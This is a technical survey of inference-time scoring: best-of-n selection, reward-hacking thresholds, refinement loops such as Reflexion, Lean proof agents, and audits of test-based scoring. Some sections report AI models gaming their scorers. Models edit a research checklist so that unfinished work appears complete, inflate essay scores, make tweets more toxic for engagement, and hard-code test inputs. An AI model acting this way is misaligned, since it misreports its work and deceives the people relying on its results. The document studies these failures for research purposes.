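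The scorer's overestimate therefore grows with n in this example, but so does the quality of the output. True reward falls only if the highest-scoring outputs are worse on average than those with somewhat lower scores. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out which kinds of scoring error cause this when true reward has a fixed maximum and minimum. With normal errors that do not depend on quality, more draws always help. With errors from the Laplace distribution, where large errors are more common, the gains level off. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, an extremely high score almost always results from an extreme error, so the average true reward drifts back to that of a single unselected output.

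Selection can do worse than that if the scorer is less consistent on bad outputs than on good ones. Even normally distributed errors can then make best-of-n worse than a single draw, because the most extreme scores go to the outputs that are scored least consistently. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of such failures, the scorer still ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 83% of the time. Benchmarks usually rate reward models by this kind of average accuracy, which depends very little on the top 1% of scores.

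### The hacking threshold

The winner's density makes it possible to calculate true reward for any n. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at score percentile u. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As an invented example, let Q(u) = u − u²⁰. Quality rises with the score up to about the 85th percentile and then falls, and outputs with the very highest scores are worthless. The expected true reward from best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20), which is 0.45 for a single draw, 0.63 for four or five draws, 0.50 for 16 and 0.22 for 64. The proxy reward keeps rising with n, so the hacking threshold is four or five draws.

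Khalaf and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, if true reward has a maximum and a minimum, average true reward either always moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or has exactly one turning point. The theorem applies to selection methods that put steadily more weight on higher scores as their strength increases, such as best-of-n with growing n.

As published, the theorem is too general. Suppose that Q(u) = 13u − 23u² + 12u³, so that quality rises, dips and rises again as the score increases. Average true reward is 1.83 at n = 1 and 1.97 at n = 2, falls to 1.88 at n = 9 and then climbs toward 2, so it turns twice. Gui and colleagues proved a version that supplies the missing condition: the curve for best-of-n can't have more turning points than Q itself. The theorem therefore holds if true reward has at most one turning point across the score percentiles. This leaves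 four regimes, which Khalaf and colleagues named:

| Regime | True reward as the score percentile rises | Effect of a larger n |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout | Always helps |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Helps up to the hacking threshold, then hurts |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Hurts at first, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout | Hurts from the second draw |

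Because n starts at 1, a system whose true reward peaks at a low score percentile can get worse from the second draw, without the initial improvement seen elsewhere in the hacking regime.

If Q has only one peak, a developer can find the best n by increasing it until one more draw stops helping, because no larger n will do better. Adding one draw to n existing draws changes the result mainly through outputs near percentile 1 − 1/n, so going beyond 100 draws is worthwhile only if quality is still rising with the score around the 99th percentile.

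### Softer selection and HedgeTune

A developer can also reduce the scorer's influence without changing n. *Soft best-of-n* picks one of the n outputs with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is 5 and n is 2, with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, it returns the higher-scoring output 88% of the time. At λ = 0, every output is equally likely. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

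The exponential comes from the objective that trades proxy reward against KL divergence. Its exact solution multiplies the generator's probability for every possible output by e^(λ × proxy reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A system cannot do this directly because the rescaling requires a sum over every text the generator might write. Soft best-of-n instead applies the same weights to the few outputs it has drawn.

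Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues proposed *best-of-Poisson*, which has one, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many outputs. The random count makes the winner's distribution very close to the exact solution. When scores are uniform, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats larger than that of the exact solution with the same expected proxy reward.

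*HedgeTune* is their algorithm for choosing the strength of any of the three methods. It needs a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score for each. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, estimates how true reward varies across them, and solves for the strength at which a little more selection no longer changes average true reward. For best-of-n, that is the n at which

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

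The expression on the left is the slope of V(n). In the example with Q(u) = u − u²⁰, the slope is zero at n ≈ 4.5, which HedgeTune would round to a whole number.

True scores are hard to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge or a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request, since the scores are needed only once, for calibration. But such a reward model is also a proxy, so HedgeTune can correct only the errors that the scorer used on every request makes and the larger-compute model does not. HedgeTune also produces a single setting for all requests, although the best n may differ between them.

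Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods in two experiments. In the first, they took 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and defined a true reward that equaled the proxy except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Because the researchers built in the flaw, the experiment shows that the method can correct a known error, but it doesn't measure how common such errors are.

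The second experiment is closer to real use. A model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 responses to each prompt. Reward models with 44 million parameters provided the proxy scores. They were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from an established reward model, whose scores served as the true reward. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human judges. Where true reward rose and then fell, a suitable n or λ recovered the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with true reward from the start, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the scorer.

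### Early results with verifiers and reward models

Best-of-n with a trained verifier goes back at least to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers had a model write many solutions to each training problem, marked each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. For each test problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter generator did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy kept rising up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. The researchers suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

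Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings for so many outputs would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and used the gold model to measure the result. The gain in gold reward closely followed a simple curve:

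gain = α√KL − β KL

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. At first the square-root term dominates and selection helps. The gain peaks at √KL = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at √KL = α/β.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the amount of training data. They found that the gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Extra data therefore helps only slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the attainable gain by about 41%.

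The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1 for large n, so their result implies that the useful n grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to a request. Drawing far more samples than that adds computation and the risk of over-optimization without raising the attainable gain. As in Gao and colleagues' work, the true reward was another model's score, so neither study shows how quickly human judges would notice a decline.

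### When more samples help and when they hurt

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the trade-off mathematically by bounding how far best-of-n can fall short of an ideal system. The bound has two main parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The other grows as √n × ε, where ε is the scorer's typical error on ordinary outputs. It grows because selection can make a rare, badly scored output up to n times as likely as it is under the generator, which multiplies the average squared error by at most n, and so the typical error by at most √n.

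For a true reward between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, the second part is 0.2 at n = 16 and 1 at n = 400, which makes the guarantee worthless. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-n does get worse at about this rate. Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, has separate settings for the number of draws and the strength of selection. It accepts outputs at random, with a probability that rises only linearly with the score above a cutoff. For a fixed strength, its guaranteed performance does not get worse as n grows, but the ideal strength depends on the scorer's unknown error.

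Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report some of the largest declines on ordinary benchmarks, using a generator with 3 billion parameters and a small reward model called OASST. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7%.

Their remedy is to penalize unfamiliar outputs. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary outputs, and they treat a poor prediction as a sign that an output is unlike those the reward model was trained on. With the penalty, GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard at n = 512, choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the penalty combined with the reward model, so the reward model's scores evidently made the choices worse on those tasks at large n. Huang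 and colleagues also used OASST as the scorer in their example of accuracy rising and then falling on GSM8K, so the two results are not fully independent evidence.

Gui and colleagues found far fewer declines. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, and scored them with four reward models. No curve showed a statistically clear decline when the reward model was given both the question and the answer. The clearest failure came when one reward model was given only the answers to MATH-500 problems. Accuracy then peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. They also analyzed a public collection of answers to five kinds of task. Failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in code generation. However, that collection has only 32 answers per prompt, so it cannot show declines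 that begin at a larger n.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer a way to reconcile these results. For a problem with right and wrong answers, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct output beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With two draws, what matters is whether a correct output usually outscores a wrong one. With many draws, the group with the wider spread of scores tends to win, even if its average is lower. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, reward hacking occurs when correct outputs have the higher average and wrong outputs have the larger standard deviation. The wrong outputs catch up at roughly

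n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Small changes in the scores can change n* greatly. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7, but if the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it is about 3,000. Yano and colleagues checked the pattern on 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, with 10,000 outputs for each and six reward models. Correct outputs had higher average scores, while wrong outputs often had a wider spread of scores. A scorer can therefore have the flaw that leads to reward hacking without causing visible harm at the n a developer uses. This may explain why a test with 32 or 256 outputs finds few declines, although differences between the reward models probably matter too.

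Even when performance doesn't decline as n grows, an imperfect scorer makes extra draws less valuable. With a perfect scorer, the system fails only if every draw is wrong, so the failure rate falls exponentially with n. The failure rate falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of n, when the scorer's errors are normally distributed.

Experiments with robots show more directly that the scorer's errors cause the decline. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, with a verifier that picks one of N proposed actions. With a perfect verifier, a larger N raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% across all 60 cases and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With one type of verifier error, safe completion on a group of human-safety tasks fell from 82% at N = 30 to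 70% at N = 75, while violations rose from 10% to 18%. The faulty-verifier results come from tasks chosen because they showed stronger hacking, so they do not show how often hacking happens.

A developer can try to detect the turning point from the scores alone. Yano and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule that fits two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the group with the higher average as correct. After at least 32 draws, the rule stops if the lower group has the wider spread and the estimated n* has passed. With a reward model that was especially prone to hacking, it improved accuracy and reduced the number of outputs on problems where hacking occurred. It brought no gain where accuracy was still rising, and it can also fail if the higher-scoring group is the wrong one.

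Gui and colleagues instead use outputs whose correctness is already known to check whether the top-scoring ones are better than average. If they are not, the method limits n for that task and reward model. In their tests, this check reliably predicted where a limit would help on new data, but a simple measure of ranking accuracy predicted it about as well.

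## Refinement loops: the scorer's feedback reaches the generator

Unlike best-of-n, which never shows the generator a score, a *refinement loop* puts the failed attempt and the scorer's response in the prompt for the generator's next output. The program-writing system's first attempt at `generate_integers` might return 10, 12 and 14 for the inputs 10 and 14, where the example requires an empty list. The system adds the actual and required results to the request, and the generator writes a second program.

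### Reflexion, step by step

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop that newer systems still copy. It has five steps:

1. The *actor*, a language model, attempts the task. It might write a function, or choose a series of actions in a simulated household.
2. The *evaluator* scores the attempt. Depending on the task, it is a comparison with a known answer, a hand-written rule, a second language model or a set of tests.
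3. If the attempt fails, a *self-reflection* model reads the attempt, the score and earlier notes. It then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try next.
4. The system stores this note in a memory that holds only the latest few, three for most tasks and one for programming.
5. The actor tries again with the stored notes in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the system runs out of tries.

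The model's weights stay the same. In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On the first try, it picked up a mug, walked to the wrong desk, and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. With a note that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, the agent succeeded on the second try.

To see how much the written reflection adds, Shinn and colleagues ran the agent on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding test results without reflection left the score at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. Reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept editing it. The gains and losses are only four problems each, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

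### Tests that the agent writes for itself

HumanEval's unit tests decide the final grade, so a programming agent can't fairly use them while it works. The Reflexion agent instead asks the model for a varied set of tests with descriptions, discards any that aren't valid code, and keeps at most six. If a program fails any of these tests, the agent reflects and tries again, and it submits the program once they all pass.

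On HumanEval in Python, this raised the share of correct programs from 80% to 91%. On 40 hard LeetCode problems, it raised the share from 7.5% to 15%, an increase of three problems. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, it lowered the share from 80% to 77%.

The difference between HumanEval and MBPP comes mostly from the quality of the agent's self-written tests. In the table, programs that passed these tests are *true positives* if correct and *false positives* if wrong. Programs that failed them are *false negatives* if correct and *true negatives* if wrong.

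| Benchmark | One attempt | Reflexion | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 99% | 1% | 40% | 60% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 84% | 16% | 59% | 41% |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60% | 68% | 87% | 13% | 37% | 63% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 84% | 16% | 51% | 49% |

When a wrong program passes its own tests, the loop stops and the agent submits the program. Suppose the agent's six tests for `generate_integers` all put the smaller input first. A program that assumes this order passes them all on the first try, so the agent never writes a reflection and the user gets a program that fails on 8 and 2. On MBPP in Python, the rates in the table imply that about 72% of the submitted programs had passed their own tests. Wrong programs that passed made up nearly 12% of all submissions, or half of the agent's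 errors. On HumanEval in Python, such programs made up about 1% of submissions.

The tests also reject correct programs. These made up 59% of the programs that failed on MBPP in Python, so the agent often received instructions to repair working code. Shinn and colleagues consider this the lesser problem, since the agent may notice that the test is wrong and leave the program alone. However, the same model writes the program and the tests, so if it misreads the request, it can make the same mistake in both.

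### Gains that relied on the right answer

Unlike the programming agent, the question-answering agent received feedback that would not be available for a new request. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one and gave the agent the result. The agent retried the questions it got wrong until it failed three times in a row on the same one. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% when it had to search Wikipedia, and from 68% to 80% when it received the relevant passages.

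A deployed system has no answer key, so these gains overstate what its users would see. The agent never retried a correct answer, so accuracy could only rise. The agent also learns from the verdict itself, since "wrong" reveals the right answer to any question with two possible answers. Shinn and colleagues checked whether the extra tries alone explain the gain. Agents that retried their failures without reflecting solved none of them, so the model was using the feedback. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can learn from a true verdict, but we can infer little from it about question answering without one.

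The household tasks fall in between. The simulator reports when a task is complete, and a hand-written rule ends hopeless attempts, such as those with more than 30 actions. With up to 12 tries per task, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. The system reset the house before each new try, which a developer can do in a simulator but rarely in a real home.

Reflexion doesn't always help even with these advantages. On 100 simulated shopping requests, the agent showed no improvement after four tries, and its notes were of little use. The small open model starchat-beta solved 26% of HumanEval with or without the loop. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) used the same design with GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and other models to control household devices, with a language model as the evaluator. They report only a marginal return compared with fine-tuned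 models on requests involving several devices, though the loop was more promising for recovering from device failures.

### One model as writer and judge

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) needs no tests or answer key. As *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes it, one model writes an output, criticizes it and revises it, repeating for a fixed number of rounds or until the criticism meets a stopping condition. Madaan and colleagues scored the results on every task with GPT-4 as a stand-in for human preference, and added blind human comparisons on some outputs for four of the tasks.

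Running a program can reveal its writer's mistakes. Self-Refine uses no such outside information, so its revisions can be only as good as the model's own judgment. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in agents that use outside tools. Because the criticism comes from the same model that failed, the criticism rarely contradicts a tool result that is well formed but wrong.

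Repeated self-revision can also make answers worse. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model's answers grew wordier as it kept revising them, and the ninth version beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. The paper adds a judge that compares each revision with the previous version and stops the loop when revisions no longer win. With the judge, the first revision beat the original 94% of the time, and the fourth beat the original every time. These win rates measure preference, which the judge also selects for, so they are weak evidence that the answers became more accurate.

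### Compilers and proof checkers in the loop

A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, rejects invalid code and reports the errors. Mathematicians use the language Lean to check proofs in the same way. They write a theorem and its proof as code, and the compiler accepts the file only if every step follows. When a proof fails, Lean returns the errors and a list of what remains to be proved.

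Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, measured what this feedback adds on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, written in Lean. Current models solved about 5% of the 100 problems when they made 20 independent attempts at each. Requena and colleagues then added parts one at a time. Showing the model its last failed proof and Lean's errors helped most, although the model tended to repeat old mistakes. A notebook that the model updates after each attempt, much like Reflexion's memory, helped second most, and tools for searching Lean's library helped less.

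The complete agent, with Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 50 rounds, proved 54.7% of all 672 problems. This isn't a clean comparison with the 5%, because the agent made more calls and could search the library and the web. Still, a scorer that only picked from the 20 independent proofs could not have done better than 5%, because so few problems had a correct proof among them.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) takes the same idea much further. The model edits a proof file, and after every edit Lean reports errors and open goals. When the model submits the file, a separate validator compares the proof with the original theorem. If the validator rejects the proof, a language model condenses the record into verified progress, lessons from failed attempts and useful theorem names. The model then continues from the same file with this summary. With GPT-5.5, a single run per problem solved 670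 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. In the paper's experiments, some successful runs took up to 1,123 rounds of reflection or 95 hours.

Solutions to old competition problems are public, and Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much of this material the models saw in training. This is less of a concern for their results on unsolved problems, where the system settled eight of 236 research statements listed as open.

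DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 PutnamBench problems with the written reflections and 554 without them. The timing of the reflections also mattered. On the 100-problem subset, Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 problems when it condensed its record after every turn, 72 when it did so every ten turns, and 60 when it waited 200 turns. Very frequent summaries lose useful detail, and a very long record seems to make the model perform worse.

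The rule for stopping also made a difference. On a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. It solved 73 when given h1's instructions and Lean tools there, and 83 in h1. In Claude Code, the model could stop without submitting its proof to the validator, or give up after a rejection. In h1, every rejection starts another round until the budget runs out. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from making the model keep using a proof checker it already had.

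More revision isn't always better than a fresh start. On five open problems from Paul Erdős's list, one long h1 attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including failures. Running three separate attempts and keeping any success cost $202 to match that rate, but with larger budgets, separate attempts reached higher success rates. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) found that success depends strongly on the first proof, and its system accepts a revision only if it is judged better than the current best proof. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes the same risk as anchoring, where a model keeps refining a wrong early idea. Independent attempts avoid this because none depends on another.

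Other groups have trained models specifically to use Lean's error messages. *OProver* (2026) lists several of these provers from 2025, including Seed-Prover and StepFun-Prover. According to *Compile to Compress* (2026), such training might work well because many different failed proofs produce a small number of error types. A model can therefore learn to repair a proof from its current text and the latest error message, without a long history.

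Even a proof checker is only a proxy. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person or a model writes that statement, and it may not match what the mathematician intended. In the collection of open problems, the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces, lacked one of its conditions. The h1 system found a short disproof of the faulty version. The validator was right to accept it, but the disproof has no bearing on the real conjecture. Moalla and colleagues treat such cases as useful error reports, and the collection's maintainers have corrected most of the faulty statements. A count of accepted proofs alone would have included these cases as successes.

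### Aiming at what the scorer rewards

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) explains that best-of-n reranking reweights outputs the generator already produces, while a critique directly changes what the generator produces.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generator solves a problem 1% of the time. Best-of-16 with a perfect scorer then solves it 15% of the time. Now suppose that each revision, made after seeing a failed test, has a 30% chance of fixing the program. One attempt and four revisions then solve the problem about 76% of the time with five calls instead of sixteen, but the five calls have to run one after another.

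Feedback can make an exploit more likely in the same way. If the generator writes a lookup table for `generate_integers` once in 10,000 attempts, a table appears among 16 draws only 0.16% of the time. In a refinement loop, the error message puts the inputs 10 and 14 and their expected result into the prompt. The generator can then add a line that returns an empty list for only those inputs, which satisfies the example without fixing the program.

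As Wahi points out, a language model usually gives some tiny probability to every possible text, so best-of-n could in theory return any of these outputs too. But the ln n limit on how far best-of-n can move a system from its generator doesn't apply to a refinement loop. The feedback can make a one-in-a-million proof or exploit likely on the second try.

### Essays that scored higher without getting better

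In 2024, three groups studied the harms of giving the scorer's feedback to the generator. The models they used are now several generations old, so the exact rates are out of date, but the study designs are still useful.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used one language model as both author and judge to revise 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The judge commented on each essay and scored it from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and the author used this feedback to revise it. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately, and gave the author and the judge each either one or three earlier rounds of the exchange. The four combinations produced 92 sequences per model, each containing the original essay and five revisions.

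Two other judges scored the essays without influencing the revisions. The first was an *offline* judge, the same model with the same scoring guide but no access to the earlier exchange. The second was a group of 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each essay, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the scores from the judge inside the loop (the *online* judge) started close to the human scores but climbed well above them. Human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar, while human ratings of depth, detail and style leveled off after one revision or got worse. With GPT-4, the online judge still gave higher scores than people did, but human scores rose in the later rounds as well.

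The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, even though it is the same model as the author and the online judge. Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that using the same model gives the author and judge the same weaknesses, so the revisions drift toward essays that both misjudge. That would have inflated the offline scores too, so most of the inflation must have come from what the online judge had seen. A judge that has asked for changes may score the revised essay higher simply because it has seen its own requests.

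The context experiment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than it first appears. When the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the online scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But each combination had only 23 starting essays, so a smaller gap could easily have gone undetected. It is also unclear why giving only one of the models extra history would reduce the gap.

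### Exploits that single attempts missed

The second 2024 paper, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, studied side effects. As Jane Pan and colleagues summarize it, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. Simulated people provided the ratings. Toxicity wasn't part of the score, so this case is more like the prompt-tuning metric that ignored a formatting rule than a judge that overrates bad essays.

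In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether feedback leads models to exploits they would otherwise hardly ever find. In their main task, the model has a checklist of research work that it hasn't completed, and the prompt states that it is too late to do the rest. The only way to earn a high reward is to edit the checklist so that the work looks finished. After each attempt, the system shows the model its reward and, if the reward is too low, asks it to reflect on how to do better before trying again.

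gpt-4o-mini edited the checklist in 2% of 512 rollouts with feedback and in none of 10,000 attempts without it. Zero cases in 10,000 attempts mean that the true rate without feedback is probably below 0.03%, so even ten independent tries per rollout would have found the exploit less than 0.3% of the time. The feedback therefore did more than give the model extra chances. For gpt-4o, the rate without feedback was 0.2%. The strongest of the four models tested reached 97% with feedback, although the two o1 models among them, OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, had only 32 rollouts each. Feedback alone never led a model to a harder exploit, rewriting the code that computes its own reward.

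The researchers chose tasks in which only cheating earned a high reward, and the system repeatedly prompted the model for a higher one. The results show how readily a model finds the exploit under that pressure, but not how often a refinement loop goes wrong on a task the model could have done honestly.

The essay and checklist experiments seem to conflict on the effect of model strength. In the essay experiment, GPT-4's scores diverged from human judgment less than GPT-3.5's did, but the stronger models cheated on the checklist more often and after fewer rounds. This may be because the two exploits work differently. The essay scores rose because the judge made mistakes, and a better model makes fewer of them. Editing the checklist takes a plan, which a better model is more likely to devise.

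### Evidence from newer models

Work since 2024 has covered parts of these experiments but has not repeated any in full. Several studies confirm that a model tends to score a text higher after a writer revises it to suit that kind of judge. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models reviewed research papers that had received low scores. After revision in response to the reviews, average scores rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers written by models and from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers written by people.

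*MaRGen* (2025) describes a system that writes market research reports, all of which scored a perfect 10 for clarity and layout after at most three reviews. The paper notes that the reviewing model may give higher scores because it expects each revision to be better. However, a model that compared versions without knowing their order also preferred the later ones, as did people in a brief inspection. This is more reassuring than the essay results, though a brief inspection is much weaker evidence than three independent ratings per essay.

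*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) uses a much newer model, GPT-5.5, which revised 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first and tenth versions of ten of those abstracts. Because the judge is another company's model, GPT-5.5 doesn't grade its own revisions, but the comparison can't show whether human readers would agree.

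*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that a different judge may not be enough protection. Zhou trained small Qwen models on their own verdicts about grade-school math answers, which is a stronger form of optimization than a refinement loop because it changes the model's weights. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the resulting wrong answers. Errors that convince one model can evidently convince others, at least when no judge has the correct answer.

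The closest current evidence on deliberate exploits comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which measured how often frontier models cheat in eight environments. Across four pairs of open models, training a model to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, raised the rate of cheating by between 32% and 170%. Common precautions at inference time reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Reasoning models also cheated the most in the checklist results.

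*Specification Self-Correction* (2025) tries to use the loop to correct flawed instructions. Models first followed instructions that contained a loophole, which they exploited 50% to 70% of the time on writing and coding tasks. Each model then criticized its own output and rewrote the instructions. This typically reduced exploitation by more than 90%, and a developer can reuse the corrected instructions for later requests.

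## What can serve as a scorer at inference time, and who can reach it

Whatever its search method, offline tuning can score prompts against an answer key, which a live request lacks. At inference time, the system needs a substitute, such as a test it can run, a proof checker, a trained verifier or another language model.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, measured how much a system loses without the answer key. They had four open models write ten answers to each MATH-500 problem and let reward models pick one of the ten. They compared the picks with those of an "oracle" that uses the answer key and returns a correct answer whenever the ten include one. The oracle did far better than the reward models, which often failed to pick a correct answer that the generators had written.

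Answer keys can also lead a scorer to reject correct answers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how researchers judge automatic bug fixes, cites a study of 177 correct fixes, 45 of which used different code from the developers' own fix. A scorer that required an exact match would have rejected about a quarter of the correct fixes.

### Tests

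Tests are the usual substitute in programming. A passing test shows that the program gave the expected result on the inputs somebody chose, but not that it would do so on others.

Some of the best measurements of how often wrong code passes tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. The system receives a description of the issue and the project's code, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. The patch counts as a solution if it passes tests taken mostly from the developers' fix.

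In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed these tests, from the 30 leading systems at the end of 2025. They had GPT-5 write extra tests for the code that each fix affects. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and further tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the collected patches (19.8%), and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

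One task was a change to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The new code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The project's test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The researchers also read 100 of the rejected patches. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the developers' fix, which a valid alternative might lack. The researchers corrected those tests by hand. Excluding those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15%.

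These percentages are shares of the patches that passed. For choosing among outputs, it is more useful to know how often the tests accept a wrong patch. The leading system's figures allow a rough estimate, assuming the stronger tests are right and every patch that failed the original tests was wrong. Under those assumptions, the system failed on 37.8% of all tasks, and the original tests accepted a wrong patch on 16.6% of all tasks. The original tests therefore accepted 16.6/37.8, or about 44%, of its wrong patches.

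Let p be the chance that a patch is correct and f the chance that the tests accept a wrong one. If the tests accept every correct patch, the share of accepted patches that are wrong is

(1 − p) f / (p + (1 − p) f)

If 44% of wrong answers pass the tests (f = 0.44) and all correct answers pass, then 21% of passing answers are wrong when the generator is right 62% of the time. On a harder task, where it is right 10% of the time, 80% of passing answers are wrong. Selection by tests is therefore least reliable on hard requests, where extra attempts would otherwise help most.

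Other audits report lower rates. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with weak tests and rejected 92 (15.7%) of the 584 patches that had passed them. But on the larger collection that Yu, Cao and colleagues used, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 patches, about 1%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong. These rates probably depend a lot on how thoroughly each audit checked for errors, so the low ones are weak evidence that the tests are good.

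The audits also used information that a deployed system lacks. SWE-ABS starts from the developers' correct patch, which the paper lists as a limitation. A system with a new bug report has to use the project's existing tests, any examples in the report, or tests it writes itself. Self-written tests can be poor, as Reflexion's were on MBPP.

Wu and colleagues describe two repair tools from before language models that searched through possible patches and stopped when one passed the tests. Wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, and widening the search made the tools find fewer correct patches. Those ratios don't apply to language models, whose first attempts are much better, but best-of-n also risks selecting a wrong patch that passes when its tests are weak.

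### Compilers and proof checkers

Having an answer key gives no advantage when the request contains everything needed to check the output. A compiler needs only the code, so it can check the output for a live request exactly as it would for a training task. But compiling shows much less than passing a test does. The version of `generate_integers` that returns 10, 12 and 14 is valid code, even though its output is wrong.

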